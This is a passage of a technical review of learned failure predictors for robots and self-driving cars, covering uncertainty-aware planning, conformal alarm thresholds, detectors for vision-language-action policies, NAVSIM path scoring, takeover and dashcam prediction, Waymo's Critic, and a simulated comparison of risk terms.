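so a collision at twice the speed costs four times as much. If P is high, the planner can lower the cost by going slowly even if it cannot rule out a collision.

In a hypothetical example, a robot should drive at 1.6 m/s, its task cost is the squared difference between its speed and that target, and λ is 5. The networks' average raw score is −4 in both a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar one, but the spread of their scores is 0.5 in the familiar corridor and 3 in the unfamiliar one. The scores do not change with speed.

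| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor, collision estimate | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Familiar corridor, chosen speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Unfamiliar corridor, collision estimate | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar corridor, chosen speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

When k is zero, the robot enters both corridors at the same speed. When k is 2, it enters the unfamiliar corridor at a fifth of that speed, so a collision there would have about a twenty-fifth of the energy. The robot can learn from such a collision and drive faster later.

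Kahn and colleagues first tested this on a simulated drone with a single obstacle and a target speed of 0.5 m/s. Taking uncertainty into account made the drone crash at lower speeds during training, but setting k too high slowed learning. To check whether general caution explained the benefit, they replaced k · s with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened performance. A constant of 100 made training safer, but the drone performed much worse. Raising λ did not make training safer either. These controls are the best evidence that the disagreement between networks carried useful information about the surroundings.

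On a real drone with a target speed of 1.6 m/s, including the uncertainty term led to substantially fewer collisions during training, especially fast ones, but the drone was still slower at the end. A pilot took over before imminent crashes, and each takeover was recorded as a collision in the training data. A small radio-controlled car, which could hit things at full speed, had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the term, and it finished almost 70% of its runs without a collision either way. The car had only two training runs per setting, and the drone had one stationary obstacle to avoid, so neither test shows how well the method would work on a busy street.

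The method also depends on the networks' predictions differing in unfamiliar situations. If all the networks treat the staircase as open floor, the spread in their predictions is small and the robot drives on. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that overly optimistic uncertainty estimates can lead to catastrophic failures and that overly pessimistic ones keep the robot too cautious.

In 2017, Richter and Roy proposed another response, detecting unfamiliar images and switching to a hand-designed controller, which must work in places the predictor does not know. Kahn and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no such controller. Their method slows the machine down instead, which does not protect one that must keep moving to stay safe.

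Uncertainty about failure differs from the dynamics uncertainty that some planners penalise. When a robot rolls towards a cloud of steam, several world models may give similar predictions of the robot's next position, while several failure predictors give different predictions of whether the steam is a wall.

A probability of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it may mean that half of many similar passes ended in a collision or that the training data included nothing similar. More data would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case. A single network that also outputs a variance does not solve this. Kahn and colleagues point out that the variance reflects randomness in the training data and need not rise for unfamiliar inputs.

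### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

Kahn and colleagues' k has no direct link to an error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from an error rate chosen in advance. To limit false alarms, engineers can use it as follows:

1. Collect N successful runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Note the highest risk score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
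3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and calculate (N + 1) · (1 − ε), rounding up.
4. Use the score at that position as the threshold and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

Suppose the highest scores in nine successful runs were 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46. For a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.31, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If a tenth run is also successful and comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance. Nine runs cannot guarantee a rate below 10%, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

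The guarantee holds for any predictor, even a useless one, because it covers only false alarms. A predictor that returns random numbers would raise false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs, but it would miss most failures. To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on failures instead. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out runs, so one unlucky set can give a higher error rate.

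The method assumes that the held-out and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order would not reveal which were which. If new lighting raised every score in the example by 0.2, six of the nine successful runs would exceed the threshold of 0.31. If it lowered only the scores of failing runs, the false-alarm rate would still look acceptable, but the system would miss more failures.

### Warnings from 25 recorded failures

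*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system that limits misses instead of false alarms. A person watches simulated drone flights and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. Each stopped flight gives one error state. The system raises an alarm if a new state is close enough to any recorded error state.

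Feldman and colleagues decide what counts as close enough by measuring the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorting these distances. With 25 error states and an accepted miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st-smallest distance, because 26 × 0.8 is 20.8, which rounds up to 21. The calculation reuses the same error states, so engineers do not have to hold any back. Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state, both when setting the threshold and when checking each new state, reduces false alarms.

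An alarm raised at the error state itself still satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee does not ensure any time to react. The person can create some reaction time by stopping flights before they become dangerous.

In simulation, a planner with no information about four pillars crashed in 52% of flights. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system crashed, though the alarm often sounded. On average across 20 repetitions, each with 25 unsafe flights for calibration and 500 for testing, the share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the intended limit. A random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, separated safe from unsafe flights about as well as the warning system once Feldman and colleagues had balanced the two classes. The forest needed some of the 25 failures for calibration.

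Feldman and colleagues then left one kind of failure out of the record by starting every recorded flight on the same side of the room. The miss rate rose well above the intended 5% as more test flights started on the other side, where the drone hit different pillars. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started there, the miss rate stayed near 5%. So the record needs to include each kind of failure, though a kind can be fairly rare in it. If half of all crashes are of an unrecorded kind and the system misses all of those, the overall miss rate is at least 50%, whatever rate the engineers chose.

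Acting on the warnings can make the recorded failures out of date. Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of changing the planner, again testing each with 25 failures and 50 test flights.

| Planner | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52% |
| Hands over to a recovery policy when a safety critic's estimate is too high | 50% |
| Avoids the flagged region almost entirely | 32% |
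| Pays a moderate penalty for entering the flagged region | 30% |
| Returns to a recorded safe flight after a warning | 14% |

Drones that avoided the flagged region crashed into the corners of the pillars, where the record contained few errors. Returning to a recorded safe flight worked better because it kept the drone in conditions the record covered. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery policy chose actions for which the critic had little data and so gave misleadingly low estimates. They adapted this method from Recovery RL but used only its initial training stage and far fewer failures, so the 50% is not a fair measure of the full method.

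For a test on a real drone, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe, for example because the drone passed too close above a table or through a ladder. In 30 real flights with the modified planner, the drone flew higher above the table and went around the ladder. Feldman and colleagues compared these flights only with simulations of the original planner, and the obstacles did not move.

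### Failure detectors for robot arms

Large learned policies make the coverage problem harder because they are meant to carry out many tasks. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for such models on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Engineers cannot record failures for every new instruction, so a detector has to detect failures in tasks that were not in its training data.

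SAFE, the detector described in that paper, uses the policy's internal activations instead of the camera image. In failing runs, these activations tend to move into the same region even when the tasks differ, for instance after the arm drops a pot. A small network turns them into a failure score at each step. The network is trained on successful and failed runs, with one label for each whole run. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets a threshold that changes over time and limits false alarms. Those successful runs come from familiar tasks, so the limit does not strictly apply to new tasks.

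FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), trains on successful runs alone and treats unusual behaviour as a sign of failure, using a conformal threshold that varies over time. Its best-performing score, logpZO, comes from a network that models normal data. The argument for this approach is that nobody can record every possible failure, and the paper reports that the method detected failures absent from its training data. *SAFE* objects that a robot doing a new task will look unusual even when it is doing well.

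*SAFE* reports a direct comparison on the same policies and simulated tasks. In LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, three were unseen. The table gives the AUC for the simpler of SAFE's two networks.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, seen tasks | logpZO, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | logpZO, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
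| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

SAFE and logpZO are almost equal on seen tasks, and SAFE is ahead on average on unseen ones. That lead comes entirely from two of the four settings. With π0 the methods tie, and with π0-FAST logpZO does slightly better. Learning from failures therefore seems to help with new tasks, but not with every policy. An AUC of 0.78 also means that the detector ranks a successful run as riskier than a failed one in about one pair in five.

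In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under other changes, including clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. As a remedy, they run the policy again under such changes and add the new runs to both the training and the calibration data. In simulation, for example, they placed extra objects in the scene without blocking the arm and had a language model rephrase each instruction in three ways. The new runs need their own outcome labels, because the policy may fail where it succeeded before.

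The figures are F1 scores, averaged over nine threshold settings and 30 repetitions. F1 is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

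SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings, but on the real arm with π0 both did worse than a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule gets a high F1 there because more than half of the runs failed. It would be useless in practice, since the arm would never finish a task, so a method can get a high F1 without being useful when failures are common.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report AUC, which rose from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on the real arm and from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0. These values are not comparable with those in *SAFE* because they come from a small set of alarm thresholds instead of the full ranking. A rule that always raises an alarm gets zero on this measure instead of the usual 0.5, so a value below 0.5 does not show that a detector is worse than guessing.

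The comparison between SAFE and SAFECAST uses the same policies and test conditions, but SAFECAST had more data. For simulated π0, the additional runs raised the number available for calibration from 50 to 140, so some of the gain may come from the quantity of runs rather than their variety. For the simulated policies, changing both scenes and instructions worked better than changing either alone. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still drop under changes that the added runs do not represent, and that their method does not restore the formal conformal guarantee.

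## Learned risk scores in road vehicles

Engineers training a failure detector for a robot arm can let the arm fail until they have enough examples, but they cannot stage collisions in traffic, and waiting for real ones takes a long time. The outcome of a manoeuvre on the road also depends on other people. If a car pulls out in front of a van and the van driver brakes, the log shows a manoeuvre without a collision, although a less attentive driver would have hit the car.

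### How far cars drive for 1,000 collisions

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that police recorded 6,180,241 crashes in 2024 and vehicles travelled 3,294,031 million miles. That is 1.88 crashes per million miles, or 1,000 crashes in about 533 million miles (858 million kilometres).

Many crashes involve several vehicles, and each vehicle could log the crash. The US National Safety Council (NSC) counts 10,945,000 vehicles in these crashes in its summary of the same data. An average vehicle therefore drives about 484,000 kilometres for each police-reported crash it is in. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would need almost four and a half years to log 1,000 crashes.

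Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes crash rates for the 220.6 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by March 2026.

| Event | Events per million miles | Distance for 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash in the US, 2024 | 1.88 | 858 million km |
| One vehicle's involvement in such a crash | 3.32 | 484 million km |
| Waymo crash with a reported injury | 0.71 | 2.3 billion km |
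| Waymo crash in which any airbag opened | 0.30 | 5.4 billion km |

At these rates, Waymo's whole driverless record contains about 157 injury crashes and 66 airbag crashes. Waymo's breakdown by type classes 73 of the injury crashes as front-to-rear collisions between vehicles and only six as involving a pedestrian. Six examples are far too few to train a model to predict pedestrian crashes. Waymo also has to report minor contacts, which are more common, but 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

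Developers therefore use other records in place of a large collection of crashes.

| Substitute | What counts as a failure | Can the trained model compare plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes | A planned path breaks a rule when a program replays it among recorded traffic | Yes |
| Driver takeovers | A person or the system itself ends automated driving | Only if planned actions are among its inputs |
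| Dashcam video | The car with the camera has a collision or near miss | No, it can only warn |

### Scoring paths against recorded traffic

Dauner and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, built a widely used source of simulated outcomes from 120 hours of recorded driving. The planner under test receives the sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along this path in a simplified view from above, ten steps per second, while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The score is

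NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

and each part lies between 0 and 1:

- **NC**, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car hits another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- **DAC**, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP**, ego progress, compares the distance covered with what a rule-based planner could safely manage.
- **TTC** is 0 if the time-to-collision, at constant speed and heading, falls below a threshold at any step.
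- **C**, comfort, depends on limits for acceleration and for how abruptly it changes.

A path that makes 90% of the possible progress and breaks no rule scores (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.96. If it breaks the TTC rule once by coming too close to another car, it scores 0.54, slightly less than the 0.58 for a car that stands still. A path that hits a cyclist scores zero.

Engineers wrote all of these rules, so a network trained to predict the scores learns hand-built safety margins, just as a network trained on proximity labels does. The scores don't show which close passes would lead to real crashes.

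Dauner and colleagues removed easy scenes, in which driving straight on at constant speed scored above 0.8. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, partly to get rid of faulty annotations. A human drive that breaks the time-to-collision (TTC) rule can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the data contain no scene in which the recorded driver came close enough to a collision to break that rule. Failures therefore come only from alternative paths in scenes that the human driver handled well.

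On the remaining test scenes, driving straight on scored 20.6 out of 100, and the human drivers scored 94.8. TransFuser, a network that imitates human driving using cameras and lidar, scored 84.0. A network that received only the car's own motion and its navigation goal scored 65.6.

### Hydra-MDP: learning to predict the scores

In 2024, 143 teams entered a competition on this benchmark. The winners, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, trained a network to score many candidate paths at once:

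1. They sampled 700,000 recorded paths and grouped them into up to 8,192 typical ones.
2. They simulated each typical path in every training scene and stored each part of the score. With about 103,000 scenes, that comes to more than 800 million simulated drives.
3. They trained the network to predict these parts from camera images and lidar, along with how closely each path resembles the human driver's.
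4. In a new scene, the network scores all the paths and the planner takes the one with the lowest cost.

The cost is

−[w₁ · log S(human) + w₂ · log S(NC) + w₃ · log S(DAC) + w₄ · log(5 · S(TTC) + 2 · S(C) + 5 · S(EP))]

where each S is a predicted score and a search over many combinations sets the weights w. As S(NC) approaches zero, its logarithm makes the cost grow without limit, so near-certain collisions are very expensive. Moderate risks may not be. Li and colleagues report typical weights of 0.1 to 1 for w₂ and 1 to 10 for w₄. With w₂ = 0.5 and w₄ = 5, a path with S(NC) = 0.90 and 90% progress beats one with S(NC) = 0.99 and 80% progress, if the other scores are equal. With both weights at 1, the safer path wins. In practice the riskier path would usually have a worse TTC score too, which counts against it.

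The results show where the learned scores helped.

| Method | NC | DAC | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| With predicted scores | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| With tuned weights and predicted progress | 98.3 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| With several larger image networks combined | 98.7 | 98.2 | 91.0 |
| Rule-based planner with exact positions | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.1 |

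Between the first and third rows, the DAC score rose by 6.9 points and the NC score by only 1.1. Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, which is useful but is weak evidence that the network learned to avoid collisions. Beating the rule-based planner is also less impressive than it seems, because Li and colleagues warn that the benchmark's version of that planner may contain errors. Predicting the parts of the score separately did help, since the result fell from 83.0 to 80.2 when they trained the network to predict only the overall score.

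### Traffic that does not react

The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot respond to a new path. Suppose a car on a side road waited in the recording because the human driver went first. If a candidate path stops to let that car out, the car still waits. If a path cuts in front of a faster car, that car does not brake and may hit the planner's car from behind. The benchmark does not count such a rear-end collision as the planner's fault, so cutting in can leave the NC score unchanged.

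Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that a planner with a high score on their measure does not always drive well in a simulator that lets it react step by step. They tested 151 planners in such a simulator, and the score predicted the results better than the usual measure, the distance from the human driver's path. Replacing the recorded traffic in that simulator with reactive cars made little difference. But those cars only followed their lanes and adjusted to traffic ahead, so the test provides little evidence about pedestrians or about drivers who negotiate at a junction.

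The second version of the benchmark, which *SimWAM* (2026) describes, uses the score

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · LK + 2 · HC + 2 · EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction, and TLC penalises ignoring traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC both measure comfort. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

*CLOVER* (2026), which uses the first version's score as its main measure of a path's quality, describes two further changes. The second version waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver also broke it in that scene. This is fair to a planner that crosses a line to pass a parked van, but it also waives the penalty for one that crosses much further than the human did. The second version also adds follow-up scenes that start from positions a planner might have reached after four seconds, and it gives the most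 weight to those closest to where the planner actually ended up. This tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors, but the follow-up scenes are created before the planner drives, so the traffic in them still cannot respond to it. *BLUE* (2026) still lists long-term interaction and accumulating errors as gaps in the benchmark's non-reactive simulation.

Researchers have kept building on the idea of scoring candidate paths. *CRAFT* (2026) cites successors including *DriveSuprim* (2026) and *Generalized Trajectory Scoring* (2025), both by groups that include several Hydra-MDP researchers, and *SparseDriveV2*, whose subtitle claims that scoring is all you need. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains on scored alternatives to the human path. Its results on the second version of the benchmark come from the best complete evaluation within each run, chosen separately for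 the ordinary and difficult test scenes. Picking results this way tends to make a method look better than it would on new scenes.

Reactive simulators avoid frozen traffic, but the labels depend on how realistically the simulated people behave. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% from its own test, which compares driving in simulation with driving on real roads. Waymo cites internal benchmarks to support its claim that its simulator is the most realistic. Neither claim rests on an outside test, and a high overall score could hide poor realism in the rare situations that lead to crashes.

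### Predicting when a driver will take over

Takeovers by the human driver are much more common than crashes, and they happen on real roads. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn et al., 2020) trained an LSTM network on takeovers from BMW research cars that had driven for three months, using data from up to ten seconds before each takeover. The network needs only the car's own motion and the number of objects the car detects. It predicted takeovers with more than 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead, which is almost 100 metres of driving at 50 km/h.

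*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* describes a later version that adds a camera-image model and averages its predictions with those of the motion model. The image model detects generally difficult situations, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead, while the motion model responds to sudden braking or swerving just before the takeover. On 14 hours of BMW driving data, the combined model was more than 85% accurate at predicting takeovers seven seconds ahead.

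Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis, also compares inputs.

| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Car's own motion | 78.8% |
| Sequence of planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

The combined model predicted over 86% of takeovers seven seconds in advance and raised false alarms on just under 15% of uneventful sequences. A car making one such prediction every ten seconds would have up to 54 false alarms an hour, far too many for a system that brakes at every alarm.

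The accuracy figures probably also come from data in which takeovers were unusually common. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a press release from Kuhn's university, TUM, gives the number of takeovers as about 2,500. At ten seconds each, these and an equal number of ordinary sequences would total almost exactly 14 hours. Kuhn also worked at BMW, and there was no public takeover data that others could use to repeat the test. The press release adds that the method can recognize only the kinds of situations it has seen before.

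These models can warn a driver that trouble is likely, but they do not show which way the car should go. A crowded junction may be risky whichever path the car takes. The model in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* does take planned paths as input, but it looks for patterns in the sequence of plans the car has made. Before using it to score an alternative path, engineers would have to show that its scores are reliable for paths the car did not choose.

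The network in *LaND* compares plans for a small sidewalk robot, not a car. It takes a camera image and a sequence of steering commands and predicts the chance that a human monitor will take over after each command. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine collected 17.4 kilometres of data in six hours, with 1,926 takeovers, or an average of one every nine metres. The monitor took over when the robot hit something, entered a street or driveway, or was about to do so.

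A takeover ends the recorded sequence, but the network has to predict several steps ahead. If the robot stopped after two steps of a planned eight, the log has no outcomes for the other six. The researchers filled the gap with random steering commands and labelled these steps as takeovers, so the network learns that a plan cannot become safe again after a takeover. They also made half of each training batch end in a takeover to give the network enough examples of them.

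On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers. A network trained to imitate the recorded driving, excluding the stretches around takeovers, averaged 13.4 metres, and an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0. These averages correspond to about 26, 172 and 1,150 takeovers, a difference too large to be luck. In another test, training on additional data from 1.3 kilometres of sidewalk raised the robot's average from 101.2 metres to 218.3. But the robot drove that same stretch before and after the extra training, and takeovers fell only from about 13 to six. The researchers measured distance between takeovers, not prediction accuracy or warning time, so their results are hard to compare with Kuhn's.

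A car company would have fewer takeovers to learn from as its system improved. *DRARL* (2025), on improving a driving policy from takeovers, notes that such cases are usually too rare to form a large dataset. Takeovers are also noisy labels. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes takeovers that the car starts after detecting a fault or danger from those that a watching driver starts. Supervision is imperfect, so some takeovers are unnecessary and some failures are missed. A takeover also prevents anyone from observing what would have happened without it.

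### Learning from dashcams

Dashcams in ordinary drivers' cars record crashes that test fleets lack. The *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) contains 1,500 videos, half of which show ordinary driving. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) reports that 400 of the other 750 show collisions and 350 show near misses. The near misses are dangerous moments that a record of collisions alone would label as safe because the driver braked or swerved in time. The labels also mark an alert interval, which runs from when a warning becomes appropriate until the collision or near miss.

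*BADAS* (2025) describes a collision predictor built by training V-JEPA 2, the video model discussed earlier with robot arms, on these clips. To reduce false alarms, its labels count only threats to the car with the camera. Many older datasets mark any accident in view, so a model trained on them may respond to a crash two lanes away as it would to an imminent frontal collision.

This removes one cause of false alarms, but clips like these cannot show how many would remain in daily use. The 750 ordinary videos last about 40 seconds each, or just over eight hours in total. Even a model that raised no false alarms in any of them could raise one about every three hours on the road. At an average speed of 40 km/h, US vehicles drive for about 12,000 hours per police-reported crash. A model with one false alarm every 100 hours would raise about 120 false alarms for each such crash, although some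 of its other alarms would correctly point to near misses.

The warnings may also come late. The study of video redundancy uses clips that end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7, 14 and 21 metres in those times. If it brakes at 5 m/s², as in the earlier example, it needs 19 metres to stop. It could therefore stop before a stationary obstacle only with the longest warning, and only if it braked at once.

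A dashcam model of this kind cannot score a plan, because its only input is video of what has already happened. It gives the same risk estimate for a scene whether the car is about to brake or accelerate. To compare those two plans, engineers would need a world model to generate video of what would follow from each, and the dashcam model would have to work on generated video. Without a world model, the dashcam model can still warn a driver or mark recordings for review.

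### What Waymo reports about its own critic

A learned score computed onboard can change a car's next movement, while one that grades recorded or simulated drives changes the car's behaviour only after engineers use the grades to train new software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned Critic of the second kind, which analyses driving logs, flags poor driving and gives feedback on driving quality.

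Waymo uses the Critic in two training loops. In simulation, the Critic helps provide the rewards and penalties that the driving software learns from. On real drives, it flags situations that the car handled badly. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the changes in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Because nobody sits at the wheel of these cars, there are no safety drivers' takeovers to learn from, so the Critic labels some of the failures instead.

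Waymo's cars have a separate onboard validation layer that checks the paths generated by the driving model and could stop a dangerous plan before the car carries it out. Waymo says explicit representations of objects and roads make these checks possible, but does not explain how much the checks rely on hand-written rules and how much on a model trained on past failures. The layer is therefore not clear evidence that a failure predictor helps control the car.

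More recent statements also favour a combination of systems. Waymo (2026) writes that vision-language models can reason about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so it uses them to give the driving system hints. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns against relying on a single end-to-end AI system because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, so his warning is also an argument for its own product. The programme of the Embedded Vision Summit, where Waymo's Chen Wu spoke in May 2026, describes the Critic as measuring performance "against safety requirements", which suggests that at least some of the Critic's standards come from people rather than recorded crashes.

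Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model and presents this as an advantage, because improving that model can improve all three. Sharing a model could also give all three the same errors. If the model mispredicts how cyclists behave in heavy rain, the car may pass them too closely, the simulated cyclists may move unrealistically and the Critic may fail to flag the problem. Real crashes would eventually reveal such an error, but this could take a long time because crashes are rare.

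The 2025 account gives no figures for how often the Critic misses dangerous driving or flags safe driving, and there appears to be no independent measurement of either. For the car as a whole, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate reflects the sensors, the driving software, the validation layer and the choice of roads as well as the Critic. To measure the Critic's contribution, Waymo would have to compare software trained with and without it, or have outside experts grade the same drives.

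## A simulated test of a learned predictor, distance, time-to-collision and model uncertainty

To isolate the effect of a risk score, engineers must change only the score, which is far easier in a simulator than on a road. Wang compared four risk terms this way in a single simulated environment: the learned failure predictor, minimum distance, time-to-collision (TTC) and dynamics uncertainty. The July 2026 paper was written for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

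### The arena and the four risk terms

The robot is a point in a square arena ten metres across, and its goal is at least four metres from its start. Each episode has eight fixed and four moving obstacles at random positions, all round, with radii of 0.3 to 0.8 metres. The moving ones travel at up to 0.6 m/s and bounce off the walls. The robot's 32-beam lidar has a range of five metres and measures where obstacles are, but not how fast they move. An episode ends when the robot hits something, reaches the goal or has taken 200 steps.

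The planner compares 50 candidate ten-step plans by the cost given at the start, which includes λ times the risk term R. Wang ran 200 episodes for each risk term at λ = 0, 1 and 5. Every setting used the same world model, the same planner, and the same 200 starts, goals and obstacle layouts.

| Signal | Risk term R | What λ = 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics uncertainty | (1/H) · Σₜ stdₖ ‖ŝₜᵏ − s̄ₜ‖ | Depends on a scaling constant |
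| Learned predictor | Σₜ g(ŝₜ, aₜ) | A certain collision costs as much as 5 m of progress |
| TTC | −(first step at which any ℓₜ,b < 0.4 m), or −H if there is none | Each step of delay is worth 5 m of progress |
| Minimum lidar distance | −minₜ,b ℓₜ,b | Each 10 cm of clearance is worth 0.5 m of progress |

H is the number of steps in the plan, ŝₜ is the predicted state at step t, aₜ is the action and ℓₜ,b is the lidar reading on beam b. For dynamics uncertainty, ŝₜᵏ is the prediction of the k-th of three world models, s̄ₜ is the average of the three predictions and stdₖ measures their spread. For a single world model, Wang instead measured the spread across 20 runs with random parts of the model switched off. Wang trained the predictor g, a small network with two hidden layers, on about 50,000 recorded steps.

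The right-hand column shows why the same λ produces different amounts of caution for different signals. At λ = 5, the planner would give up half the width of the arena to enter the 0.4-metre zone one step later. The same weight on the predictor has a much weaker effect, and Wang did not test a higher one. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately for each signal and plot collisions against goals reached.

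### Collision rates

| | Dynamics uncertainty | Learned predictor | TTC | Minimum lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, λ = 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Collisions, λ = 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| Collisions, λ = 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.97 | not reported | 1.00 |

The learned predictor cut collisions from 52 to 28 in 200 episodes. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even without using the pairing (z ≈ 3.0). Wang calls it a reduction by "an order of magnitude", which would have left a collision rate of about 2.6%, but the actual rate was 14%, a little over half the original. Wang also writes that such a predictor recovers most of the benefit of direct measurements. The predictor lowered the collision rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 25 for the distance signal and 15 for TTC. It therefore recovered about half the benefit of distance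 and most of the benefit of TTC, from which it differed by only six episodes.

Minimum distance was clearly the safest signal, with two collisions in 200 episodes. Given that result, the true collision rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

The rise in the collision rate from 26% with no risk term to 34% with the uncertainty penalty is the most surprising result and needs the most careful interpretation. Wang reports a test of uncertainty against the predictor at λ = 5 (34% against 14%, p < 0.0001), but not against no risk term. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the difference would give z ≈ 1.75 (p ≈ 0.08), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The penalty added a net 16 collisions, which would be significant in a paired test if fewer than about 67 of the 200 courses had different outcomes with and without it. The paper does not report how many did. It is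 fairly safe to conclude that penalising uncertainty did not help here, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

Uncertainty also took the longest to compute. An episode took 1.0 seconds without a risk term, 1.1 with the learned predictor, 1.4 with uncertainty estimated from three world models, and 4.2 with uncertainty estimated from 20 runs of one model.

### Confident predictions of a crash

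Wang's explanation is that a world model can predict a crash with little uncertainty. Once the lidar has picked up an obstacle, the robot's path past it or into it is easy to predict. The predictions vary most in open areas that the training data hardly cover. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore steer the robot from open space to familiar areas near obstacles.

To support this, Wang measured how uncertainty correlates with closeness to the nearest obstacle across about 50,000 states.

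| Region | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All states | 0.108 |
| Open space, nothing within 1.5 m | 0.04 |
| Near fixed obstacles | 0.21 |
| Near moving obstacles | −0.06 |

These correlations show that uncertainty is a poor guide to danger, but not that it falls as danger rises, as Wang's abstract suggests by calling the signal "anti-correlated with safety". Overall, uncertainty is slightly higher near obstacles, and its AUC of 0.60 is slightly better than guessing. The correlation is negative only near moving obstacles, and at −0.06 it is very close to zero. Moving obstacles could still account for the extra collisions if they cause most crashes, but the paper does not separate crashes by type of obstacle.

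The measurement also leaves out the differences between actions, because Wang averaged the uncertainty over 20 different actions for each state. A planner comparing plans from the same state can rely only on those differences. The definitions are also inconsistent. Closeness is the negative of the shortest lidar reading, so it can never be above zero, but the regions near obstacles are defined as those where it exceeds 0.8. It is therefore unclear how close to an obstacle these regions were.

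### Missing goals and unexplained figures

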